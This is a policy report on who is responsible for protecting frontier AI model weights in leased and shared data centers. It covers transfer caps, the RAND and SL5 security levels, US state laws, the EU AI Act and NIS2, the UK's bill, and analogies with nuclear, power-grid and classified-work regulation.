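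The cap also slows the developer's own transfers. A company that trains a model at one site and serves it from five others has to send the weights out five times, and at 10 megabits a second each 2-terabyte copy would take more than two weeks. The company has to either exempt these transfers from the cap, which creates an opening an attacker could try to use, or carry encrypted disks between sites. A network cap also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, since 2 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

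Nobody has published a general rule on who sets the cap at a rented site. The company that controls the network equipment is able to set it, though a contract could give the duty to another party:

| Arrangement | Who can set a cap |
|---|---|
| Developer owns and runs the site | The developer |
| Rented cloud machines | The developer, in its account settings; the provider, on its own network |
| Rented bare-metal servers | The developer, on the servers; the provider, on its network cards and routers |
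| Developer's own machines in colocation | The developer, at the edge of its cage; the landlord, only on lines that it supplies |
| Model handed to a platform such as Bedrock | The platform's operator |

A cap on outbound data restrains only people who can't change it. If the developer sets the cap in its cloud account, any of its administrators can remove it, and so can an intruder who steals the right password. If the provider sets the cap on its routers, a break-in at the developer won't remove it, but the provider's own network staff still can. A developer worried about both threats would want two caps, one under each company's control, so that a thief has to defeat both. CoreWeave's network cards, which enforce rules independently of the customer's operating system, would be a natural place for the provider's cap.

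Renters would have to negotiate a cap on data transfers, because cloud providers earn money by moving data quickly and a mistaken cap could interrupt a customer's service. The contract would also need to specify who may raise the cap, how many people must approve the change, and how soon the company making the change must notify the other. Otherwise, someone might be able to get the cap lifted with one call to the provider's help desk.

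### What the highest security level asks of a site

RAND, an American research institute, published a scale for the security of model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts |
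| SL3 | Organized criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

RAND's scale first includes insiders at SL3. In the argument about Anthropic's policy, a reader searched the RAND report and found that "insiders" almost always means employees, although the phrase "e.g., company employees" could include others. The scale therefore doesn't settle whether a host's technicians count as insiders.

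Anthropic recommends that the industry protect its most dangerous categories of model at roughly SL4. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky has argued that higher standards such as SL5 aren't currently possible.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its members include security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and colocation providers. Version 0.1 of its standard, from March 2026, acknowledges contributions from Clinton and the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, which runs sites for Anthropic, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

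The rules for buildings draw on the US intelligence community's standards for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Any system that can reach the protected models must be in a "Red Zone", a windowless enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, and power filters stop information from leaking through the electricity lines. Every entrance has a mantrap. Two people with the highest of five clearance levels must always be present, and anyone without that clearance, including vendors, needs a cleared escort throughout the visit.

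The network must have no connection to the outside world. Inside the network, the weights are kept in smaller "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed software can run. Each enclave is confined to a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Larger transfers must be made on encrypted disks.

For accelerators, the standard requires the full set of confidential-computing features, including encrypted links between chips and memory that the server can't decrypt even with administrator rights. It also requires tamper protection for the parts of the chip where the weights are readable. Manufacturers have to include these features before they finalize a design, so buyers must request them years ahead. Buyers test a sample of the chips before accepting delivery.

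Suppliers face continuous assessment and inspections for counterfeit or altered parts. Flow-down clauses must pass the requirements on to subcontractors, and buyers should examine suppliers three levels down the supply chain.

The standard gives most of the duties to "the organization", as if only one were involved. A developer that owns its site could at least start on them by itself, but at Abilene they would be split across several contracts. Crusoe and its investors own the building, so only they could build the Red Zone, and a tenant can't easily add one to a hall already full of machines. Oracle owns the chips, so it would have to require the security features in its purchase contracts. Where a financing vehicle buys the chips, as in Anthropic's deals with Broadcom, the developer has to get its requirements into another company's order.

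Staffing would be harder to divide. If a chiller pipe leaks inside the Red Zone at night, the landlord's technician can't go in without a cleared escort. If the developer employs the escorts, it needs staff at every rented site around the clock. If the cloud provider employs them, the developer relies on the provider's vetting to protect it from the provider's staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state, and suggest that governments may have to help. Vetting by a government agency would at least give a developer a reason to trust another company's escorts.

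Cloud providers usually manage their servers remotely, which an isolated network would prevent. They would need a separate management system inside each protected site and cleared staff to run it. An isolated network also can't serve customers over the internet, so the standard fits training and internal research, but not the SpaceX clusters if, as seems likely, Anthropic uses them to serve customers. Developers may end up keeping their most sensitive models at a few isolated sites and renting ordinary capacity for the models they sell.

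The draft leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share, a problem that would come up immediately at a site housing two cloud companies. It also leaves open whether a private company's certification of its own site means much. Under the current text, the chief security officer or the site's security manager approves the building. If that manager works for the landlord, the developer would be relying on the landlord to assess its own walls and guards.

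Anthropic's twenty-year lease at TeraWulf's Kentucky campus covers space due in 2027 and 2028, just before the task force's target date. If a lease like that doesn't require the landlord to meet the standard, or at least to design the space so it can be upgraded later, the developer could spend most of the term in a building that would need major reconstruction to protect its most valuable models.

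## Whom do current laws bind?

No landlord or cloud provider has to follow the SL5 draft unless a contract requires it. Some laws impose security duties on the companies in an AI data center, but different laws cover different companies. Three American states regulate developers. The European Union regulates developers under one law and cloud and data-center companies under another. The US government has attached security terms to chip exports and defense contracts.

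State laws on developers protect the model weights but not the building, and state laws on infrastructure do the reverse. The European laws mostly don't follow this division.

### State laws on developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some of its duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

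All three laws bind "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The security duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027. It adds that the developer's location doesn't matter if people in the state can use its model.

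A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by internal or external parties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same clause, which becomes binding in Illinois in 2028.

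The clause applies wherever the weights are, whether on a neocloud's servers or in the developer's own building. It also avoids the dispute about whether a host's staff are insiders, because it covers both insiders and outsiders. But it sets no minimum standard. A developer could probably comply even if its framework excluded attacks by a host's technicians, as Anthropic's old policy arguably did, as long as the developer described its practices accurately and followed them.

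The word "unreleased" is also unclear, and none of the three laws defines it. It could mean weights that the developer hasn't published, which would include the copies of Claude that probably run at SpaceX's clusters. It could also mean the weights of models that aren't on sale yet, which would exclude those copies. The first reading seems more natural, because a model that customers use over the internet still has secret weights.

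The laws give companies no duties for hosting models. Companies that only host or deploy other developers' models aren't frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the other two states use nearly the same definition. A host that also trains frontier models has duties only for its own models. At Colossus 2, SpaceX would need a framework that protects Grok's weights, but the framework wouldn't have to mention Claude's.

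The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering the data-center building. It required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act adopted California's wording, which doesn't mention physical protection.

New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts but not its data centers, so it will not show either state who hosts the weights. Both laws penalize "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current statement. A platform such as Bedrock arguably operates the models it runs for customers, but the laws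 require the developer to file, so a court would probably not extend the penalty to the platform.

### What the states learn after a theft

Under all three laws, stealing a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone copied a model from a rented data hall and nobody was hurt, the developer would not normally have to report it. When an incident must be reported, California gives the developer 15 days from discovering it, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe it occurred. These deadlines depend on what the developer knows, but none of the laws requires a host to tell the developer anything.

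Members of the public can also report incidents, so a host's technician could contact the state directly. But California's new whistleblower rules, like those in Illinois, restrict only frontier developers. If a neocloud fired the technician for reporting, the technician would have to rely on general employment law.

Only the state attorneys general can sue over violations of the frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in rent, or about $1 million every 35 minutes, so the penalties probably deter less than the publicity.

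New York lets a large developer argue that someone else may be responsible for the harm from an incident. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as a way for companies to separate what they controlled from what third parties controlled. The provision doesn't clearly excuse a developer that broke its own framework. New York could penalize a developer that promised to vet its hosts and didn't, but a careless host would have broken no duty under the act.

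Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and assess its internal controls, including how its contractors carry them out, so the auditor might ask about a cloud provider. The act gives auditors access to the materials they need but no right to enter a host's building, so the developer would have to obtain that right by contract.

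### Europe's security code for developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies. The security chapter's drafters estimated on artificialintelligenceact.eu that it was likely to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

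Signatories define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) then lists measures for protecting unreleased weights. In a neocloud's leased hall, several companies would have to carry them out:

| Measure in the Code | Who would probably do the work |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights | Developer, with the neocloud's server records |
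| Encrypt weights in storage and transport, with keys in secure hardware | Developer |
| Use confidential computing, as appropriate | Developer and neocloud |
| Limit data-center access to required staff and inspect for unauthorized people and devices | Landlord and neocloud |
| Check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can reach the weights or the systems that control access to them | Each person's employer |
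| Limit how fast data can leave through software with access to the weights | Developer, or whoever runs that software |

The Code's duties on physical access make it much stricter than the state laws. These duties also apply to weights held in other companies' buildings, because the register covers "all devices and locations". But only the developer signs the Code, so the developer needs contracts that make its hosts cooperate. A yearly audit like the one in Transport for London's contract would be poorly suited to regular inspections for hidden devices.

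A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change in a report to the Commission's AI Office. If a landlord refused an inspection, the developer couldn't just report the refusal. It might instead encrypt everything, add its own cameras, or move the model elsewhere. This should give developers a reason to prefer hosts that accept inspections, though the Commission has had only four months to enforce the rules.

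The security commitment doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. As open-weight models improve, the commitment will stop covering older commercial models, even if their developers still keep the weights secret.

The Code is stricter about theft than the American state laws are. Signatories commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. Here too, the deadline starts only when the developer learns of the breach.

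### Europe's rules for clouds and data centers

NIS2, the European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, regulates the hosts themselves. Member states have to write it into national law, and several did so late. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds detailed requirements that have applied directly in every member state since November 7, 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*.

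The regulation lists cloud providers and data-center providers separately and sets duties for each. The directive defines a cloud service as on-demand access to a scalable, elastic pool of shareable computing resources. A data-center service houses, connects and operates IT equipment and includes the facilities for power and cooling. So when Equinix rents space to a neocloud, both companies are bound, whatever their lease says. South Korea reached a similar result after the Kakao outage.

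A European equivalent of Anthropic's long, exclusive deal for bare-metal servers at Colossus 1 would probably count as a cloud service. Such a deal doesn't look very elastic or shareable, but the directive's introduction lists infrastructure rental and private clouds among the services it covers.

The directive's introduction excludes corporate data centers "owned and operated by the entity concerned, for its own purposes", but Hogan Lovells, a law firm, points out that the binding definition doesn't contain this exclusion. The firm also finds no exemption for companies that serve their own corporate group, so a subsidiary that runs a data center for its parent is probably covered.

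An AI developer that owned and ran a European data center to train its own models would probably have no NIS2 duties as a data-center provider. It would have them if it rented out part of the site, as SpaceX does in Memphis. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might also be a cloud provider, because the directive counts software sold as a service as cloud computing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) covers physical threats as well as hacking. Its introduction lists theft, fire, unauthorized physical access, sabotage and insider threats. Providers should also monitor for unusual outgoing traffic and let outside maintenance companies connect only for a set period. SF Compute's rule against metering would be hard to reconcile with the traffic monitoring.

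Under the regulation, providers should also write security clauses into contracts with their direct suppliers and, where applicable, check suppliers' backgrounds. A neocloud would therefore put security terms in its lease, and the landlord would do the same in its contract with any company it hired to run the building, as CyrusOne hired JLL. But the neocloud's duty doesn't extend to that company, and the developer, as the neocloud's customer, has no right to see either contract.

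Data-center and cloud providers must both report significant incidents to a national authority, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. As Mayer Brown (2024) summarizes the regulation, a data-center provider must report if someone compromises physical access to the site, or if a suspected attacker compromises the data it handles. The corresponding rule for cloud providers also covers suspected malicious access to customers' data, so an attacker copying the weights of a single customer's model should require a report.

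Customers get less protection from the reporting rules. Providers must notify them, where appropriate, of significant incidents likely to harm the service. A thief who copies a model without interrupting the service may not trigger that duty, so the developer would depend on its contract for notice.

### Britain's bill

Britain regulates cloud providers under rules from 2018 that leave out data centers. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill to add them. It would cover data centers with at least one megawatt of IT capacity, or at least ten megawatts if a company runs the data center only for itself. Any frontier-scale site would exceed both thresholds, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by building for its own use, as it could in the EU.

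Operators would have to manage risks to their network and information systems and report serious incidents, first within 24 hours and then in full within 72. The government could also designate critical suppliers and regulate them directly, which might cover an important contractor that has no contract with the developer. Most of these duties need further regulations before they start, so they were probably not in force in December 2026.

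Britain's rules on weights are in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary and is meant to form the basis of a global standard. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) explains that under the code, developers and the companies that operate AI systems share responsibility for tracking and securing assets, but developers alone are responsible for protecting confidential weights. A developer with a host in Britain would therefore have a voluntary duty to protect the weights, while the bill would give the host compulsory duties for the site.

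### Chips and defense contracts

The United States has no general counterpart to NIS2 for commercial data centers. A recent executive order on frontier models set up a voluntary regime, according to Crowell & Moring. The federal government has instead attached security conditions to things companies want from it, such as export licenses or contracts.

The most ambitious attempt was the Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how many advanced chips could go to most countries. Companies could avoid many of those limits by becoming approved operators, known as validated end users, which required them to meet security conditions. These included the US government's FedRAMP High standard for cloud services and requirements for physical and personnel security.

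The rule's conditions applied to the company approved to receive and run the chips. A cloud provider in a leased building would have needed its landlord's help to meet the physical requirements, but the provider would have answered to the Commerce Department. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, making it an unusual attempt to cover the site, the chips and the weights in one law.

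The rule never took full effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, but two days earlier the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The same day, the department published guidance on the diversion of American chips and the risks of using advanced Chinese ones. It did not replace the rule's worldwide security conditions, and went back to deciding on exports through country rules and individual licenses. A license can still include security terms, but outsiders rarely see them.

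Defense contracts are a narrower way to impose security duties. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to write a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI it buys and to include that framework in its contracts. The section covers model weights. Unlike the three state laws, it covers contractors that store or host the AI as well as those that develop it.

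The duty depends on a contract with the department, though. A neocloud could have to meet the framework when it hosts a model for a defense customer, but would not have to when it hosts the same developer's commercial service. The terms would apply to a landlord only if the contractor passed them on.

### A US developer's weights in a leased European hall

Suppose an American developer rents servers from a neocloud that has its main EU office in Germany. The neocloud leases a data hall in Finland from a Finnish data-center company, which provides the power, cooling and guards. The servers hold the weights of the developer's newest model, which it sells in Europe and the United States.

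The neocloud and the landlord answer to different authorities. Under the European Union's NIS 2 Directive, each EU country generally supervises the cloud and data-center providers whose main EU establishment is there.

| Party | Law | Main security duty | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU AI Act, usually through the Code | Protect the weights and the physical infrastructure | European Commission |
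| Developer | SB 53, and from 2027 the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Describe and follow its own practices for protecting weights (in Illinois, from 2028) | State agencies and attorneys general |
| Neocloud | NIS2 as a cloud provider | Protect its systems, vet direct suppliers and report incidents | Germany |
| Landlord | NIS2 as a data-center provider | Protect the site and its systems and report incidents | Finland |
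| Financing vehicle that owns the chips | None of these | None | None |

Suppose a technician from the landlord's cooling contractor takes a disk from a server. If the landlord notices first, it has 24 hours to warn the Finnish authority that someone has compromised physical access. It may have no legal duty to tell the neocloud, because the service still works, but the lease probably requires it to. Once the neocloud learns that a thief has its customer's data, it has to warn the German authority. Its contract with the developer sets when it must tell the developer, which then has five days to report the theft to the Commission if it follows the Code.

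Two governments could therefore know about the theft before the developer does. If the disk was encrypted and the developer kept the key elsewhere, the delay would matter much less.

The developer would also have no reason to notify California unless somebody was hurt. The same rule would apply in New York and Illinois from January.

The duties would change if the servers held a research model that the developer never intended to sell in Europe. The AI Act mainly applies to models that a developer puts on the EU market, so it might not cover that copy, even though an unreleased research model may be the one that a foreign state most wants to steal. NIS2 would still bind the neocloud and the landlord. California would still require the developer to protect the weights, although its regulators could not inspect the hall without help from the Finnish authorities.

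### Laws against layers

"Yes" in the table means that the law requires protection for that layer. It doesn't mean that the protection would stop a capable attacker.

| Law | Party bound | Building | Hardware | Network | Weights | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer | No | No | Only as its framework provides | Unreleased weights, to the developer's own standard | In force |
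| New York RAISE Act | Developer | No | No | As in California | As in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | No | No | As in California | As in California, with a yearly audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026; signing the Code is voluntary |
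| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | Cloud provider and data-center provider, separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as customer data | In force, through national laws and directly |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience measure | Data-center operators, cloud providers and designated suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as customer data | Introduced in 2025; main duties need further regulations |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Approved chip operators; exporters of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Export limits on some closed models | Rescinded in May 2025 |
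| US defense authorization act, section 1513 | Defense contractors, including hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law since December 2025; applies through contracts |

As expected, the state laws protect the weights but not the building. The EU's Code is an exception because it makes the developer responsible for physical access to wherever its weights are kept. NIS2 is a less clear exception. It protects weights in the same way as any other customer's files, and nothing in it requires a host to guard a frontier model more closely than a retailer's sales records, although a provider is supposed to consider how sensitive its systems are.

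Some landlords may also fall outside all of the commercial laws. A landlord that supplies only the shell of a building doesn't provide power, cooling or operations, so it probably doesn't offer a data-center service under NIS2. It can still sell the building, and it may keep a right to enter for repairs. The tenant would have to control sale and entry through the lease.

European law binds most of the companies that run such a site but makes none of them responsible for the whole site. The German authority can examine the neocloud, the Finnish authority can examine the landlord, and the Commission can question the developer. The directive encourages national authorities to cooperate, but they and the Commission enforce different laws. If each company met its own duties and a cooling technician still had unescorted access to the racks, the three supervisors would have to work out together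 who was responsible.

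## How do nuclear, power-grid and classified-work rules divide duties between owners and operators?

For decades, American regulators in three other fields have dealt with facilities that one party owns and another runs or occupies, and each field divides the duties differently. Several companies may own a nuclear reactor that another company runs. One company may own a power plant that another operates. Defense contractors keep classified information in offices they rent from ordinary landlords.

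### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. *Owners of Nuclear Power Plants* (Reid and White, 2002), a list compiled for the agency, notes that a plant can have several owners with different shares and that the operator may be yet another company. The NRC puts all of them on the license. The operator may possess, use and operate the reactor, while an owner that doesn't run the plant may only possess it. Some licenses cover only possession, which lets a company hold nuclear material without using it or running a nuclear facility (NRC glossary, *Possession-only license*).

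Three utilities in the GPU group owned Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and their sister company GPU Nuclear ran it. Unit 1 is next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979.

A passive co-owner mainly has to show that it can pay. The NRC checks whether the owners together can cover the cost of building and running the plant, although since 1984 it has skipped this check for electric utilities at the operating-license stage. It also checks that there will be money to dismantle the plant, and reactor licensees report on those funds every two years. A passive owner doesn't have to show that it can run a reactor, because its license gives it no control over matters such as access to nuclear material. For the same reason, the NRC has less need to restrict the company's foreign shareholders, unless the ownership agreement gives the company unusual powers.

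Passive owners still carry some risk if another owner fails. In 1999 six co-owners, including Austin Energy and a Vermont electric cooperative, asked the NRC to promise never to make them pay more than their contracts required. They also wanted the agency to seek money for new safety requirements from the operator first. The NRC refused both requests in 2000. According to the NRC's *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, every co-owner is a co-licensee and is ultimately responsible for complying with the license. The agency added that always looking to the operator for money made no sense because the operator may own little or none of the plant.

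In practice the NRC expects each owner to pay its own share. It would ask one owner to cover another's costs only if public safety required it and other remedies, such as action by rate regulators or bankruptcy courts, had failed. It would not ask owners with very small shares, though it declined to say how small. An owner that paid extra could still sue the one that defaulted. The agency said it had never approved the owners' cost-sharing contracts and had only checked that the group as a whole could pay. The contracts therefore couldn't limit what the agency might demand.

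The NRC cited a few cases where it had already spread responsibility this way. One concerned the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, whose largest owner went bankrupt in 1988. Another was an order against Safety Light Corporation that also named the company's predecessor and several of the predecessor's subsidiaries, so a company can't easily escape its cleanup duties by reorganizing.

### What happens when a reactor changes hands

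Under the eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*, a federal rule dating from 1961, nobody may transfer a reactor license, or control of one, without the NRC's written consent. This covers indirect and involuntary transfers as well as ordinary sales. The buyer must explain the reason for the deal and provide much of the same information about its identity, skills and finances as a new applicant. The NRC can also ask for the current licensee's written consent, or for a court order showing that the buyer has a right to the site. It publishes a notice of each application, and the eCFR sets out how the public can request a hearing.

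A companion rule lets owners mortgage a reactor without asking the NRC each time. But a lender can't take possession until it has its own license or the NRC has approved a transfer.

NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers* distinguishes between the creation of a new holding company above an existing licensee, the sale of a passive owner's stake, and the complete transfer of ownership and operation. Staff and procedures at the plant usually stay the same, so the review is mostly financial. Hiring an outside company to run the plant can also require NRC consent. According to NRC (1999), a staff paper, the need for consent would depend on how much control over operations the owner gave up and how much autonomy the new operator received.

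The owners of Three Mile Island sold Unit 1 to AmerGen, a joint venture of PECO Energy and British Energy. American law bars foreign control of a reactor, so when the NRC approved the sale in 1999, it required that US citizens hold AmerGen's top posts and have authority over safety and security. The NRC has reviewed more than 115 license transfer applications since then, according to its *Reactor License Transfers*.

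Some of this would fit AI data centers well. The entities set up to own Anthropic's chips resemble passive co-owners, because they hold title and don't run anything. A rule on involuntary transfers would help with leases like CoreWeave's, under which a lender could foreclose and bring in a new landlord. The staff paper's question about control and autonomy is the right one to ask when an owner like CyrusOne hires another company to run its buildings.

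Nuclear co-ownership rules are harder to apply to data-center tenants. Co-owners of a reactor hold shares in the same asset, so they can divide its costs in proportion. At Abilene, Crusoe's venture owns the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI owns the model. If someone stole the model, it isn't clear what it would mean for one company to bear 30 percent of the responsibility. The NRC could also make a reactor's remaining owners pay to clean up the site, but payment can't recover a model that has been copied.

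Transfer reviews also take months, and reviewers generally assume that the plant will keep running as before. Anthropic and SpaceX can end their agreements on 90 days' notice after the initial terms. When a new tenant takes over a data hall, the machines, the software and the people with access may all change within a few weeks, so a check on the buyer's finances would miss most of what matters for security.

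Finally, the NRC has a lot of precedent. It could cite a 1978 decision about the Marble Hill plant in Indiana to show the six co-owners that all co-owners are licensees. An agency licensing AI data centers for the first time would have no such decisions and would have to define "control" in its rules before anyone applied.

### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the electricity grid, which become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC registers companies by function rather than licensing them, and each standard binds the functions it lists. Generator owners and generator operators have different sets of duties, and a company that is both registers as both.

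ReliabilityFirst's *Organization Registration* describes two ways companies can rearrange these duties. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that handle registration for NERC.

| | Joint registration | Coordinated registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | One lead company, on behalf of its members or related companies | Each company, all for the same function |
| What they file | An agreement under which the lead accepts all the duties for that function | An agreement that lists which company has which duties |
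| Who answers for a violation | The lead company | The company that the agreement makes responsible for that duty |

Joint registration suits cooperatives, where a central body can deal with the regulator for many small utilities. If a member's technician makes a mistake, the penalty falls on the lead company, which can recover the money from the member if their agreement allows it. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, so a company would want firm control over the members before agreeing to lead.

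Under coordinated registration, the company that took on a duty is penalized for violating it, and a clear written agreement protects the others. ReliabilityFirst, which is not a party to the agreement, checks it before accepting it and may spot a duty that no company has taken on. If ReliabilityFirst missed one, every company registered for the function could presumably still be penalized, because each would have had that duty without the agreement.

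Both arrangements have limits that would matter at a data center. ReliabilityFirst describes joint registration as something a company does for "its members or related entities", which may not cover a landlord and an unrelated cloud provider. MRO's *Entity Registration*, from the regional body for much of the Midwest, is looser and lets the lead register for other parties that meet the criteria for the function. Coordinated registration requires everyone to register for the same function, so an owner and an operator couldn't use it to trade duties.

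### Registering data centers

NERC is now applying this system to data centers, which until recently were just large customers, because they can drop off the grid together. On July 22, 2026, a fault occurred on the system of Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia. Dominion's equipment cleared it as expected, but data centers in the area still cut their demand by about 3.8 gigawatts, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026). That is about three times the power demand of the computing equipment at Colossus 2. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand constantly, so a sudden drop of this size endangers everyone connected.

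Six days earlier, FERC had ordered NERC to file its first standards for data centers by December 31. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) says that voluntary timelines did not offer enough certainty.

NERC's first draft, in April, had a single category called the Computational Load Entity, which ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, summarized as either the end user or the company hosting end users. In August, after a round of public comments, NERC (2026) replaced it with separate registrations for a Computational Load Owner and a Computational Load Operator. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) describes the owner as the company that "owns and maintains" the site and the operator as the company that operates it.

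NERC also raised the size threshold from 20 to 50 megawatts and the connection voltage from 60 to 100 kilovolts. It estimated that the 50-megawatt threshold would still cover about 86 percent of American data-center load at the end of 2027, compared with 80 percent for a 75-megawatt threshold. Walton (2026) reported in October, in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, that the industry had passed the standards in a final ballot. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman expected approval in early 2027.

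In the August drafts that Meier summarized, the duties fell as follows:

| Duty | Owner | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with studies before the site connects to the grid | Yes | No |
| Show that computer models of the site match its real equipment | Yes | No |
| Install and maintain recorders on its circuit breakers | Yes | No |
| Set up a process for protection settings | Yes | No |
| Give grid operators the operating data they ask for | Yes | Yes |
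| Follow grid operators' instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a line open to grid operators and train staff to take spoken instructions | No | Yes |

This split is sensible because the owner mostly gets duties about equipment and the operator gets duties about people. But it's hard to apply to a site like Abilene, where Oracle and Crusoe could both be considered operators. The definition of an owner is also hard to apply, because in some whole-building leases the tenant does nearly all the maintenance, so no single company both owns and maintains the site.

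The developer may have no duties, even though its training run determines how much power the machines draw. *Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that the name in a registration may not show who can cut the load or manage the AI workloads. It recommends asking who carries out each task and who answers for the result, since these are often different people. One of its questions is who would respond to a grid operator's order at 2 a.m. on a holiday weekend. The same question would be worth asking about an order to disconnect a cluster during a suspected theft.

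The grid system's most useful feature for AI security is that it assigns duties for a function at a site, not for each customer relationship. Under a similar system, a cloud provider with hundreds of customers would register once for each site. If a customer left after three months, nothing would need to change unless the new customer took over some of the work. The duty to keep recorders would also carry over, for example as a duty to keep door and network logs and hand them over on request.

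Theft of model weights is harder to detect than a grid failure, though. Grid operators could see 3.8 gigawatts disappear without being told, and the recorders could then help them work out which sites had dropped and why. A thief can copy model weights without disrupting the power supply or the servers. A regulator would therefore depend on the companies it regulates to learn of the theft, and a written split of duties is much less useful if nobody knows there was a violation.

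NERC also moved quickly, mostly by reusing language from existing rules for power plants and transmission lines. Its drafting team started work in May 2026 and had standards ready for a vote in September. These standards cover electricity, not the protection of secrets, and Meier notes that NERC's large-load group passed its security work to a separate group. Anyone writing security rules for model weights could start from the NIST and RAND material but would have no existing mandatory standard to copy.

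### Classified work in leased buildings

Companies that handle American government secrets follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, or NISPOM. The Department of Defense (2020) made it a federal regulation. It binds contractors, licensees, grantees and certificate holders that receive or produce classified information. Each company needs a government clearance, and so do the employees who will see the information.

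The contractor is responsible for the room where it keeps classified material, whether or not it owns the building. The storage section in the eCFR requires it to use approved safes, a vault built to a federal standard, or an open storage area. The walls, floor and ceiling of an open storage area must be permanent and joined together so that a break-in leaves visible damage. Large vents need bars or an equivalent barrier. If the room has a false ceiling or a raised floor, as many data halls do, the contractor needs procedures to ensure the hidden space is intact. The rule doesn't override local building codes, and a contractor that can't satisfy both must tell the government agency that oversees it.

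The contractor also has to name people responsible for security. Under the rule's section on staff duties in the eCFR, a facility security officer supervises the protective measures, and a senior official runs an insider-threat program. A corporate group can share one program, but each cleared company still has to appoint the official separately. A requirement like this would have avoided some of the argument about Anthropic's policy, because each company would at least have had a named person to ask.

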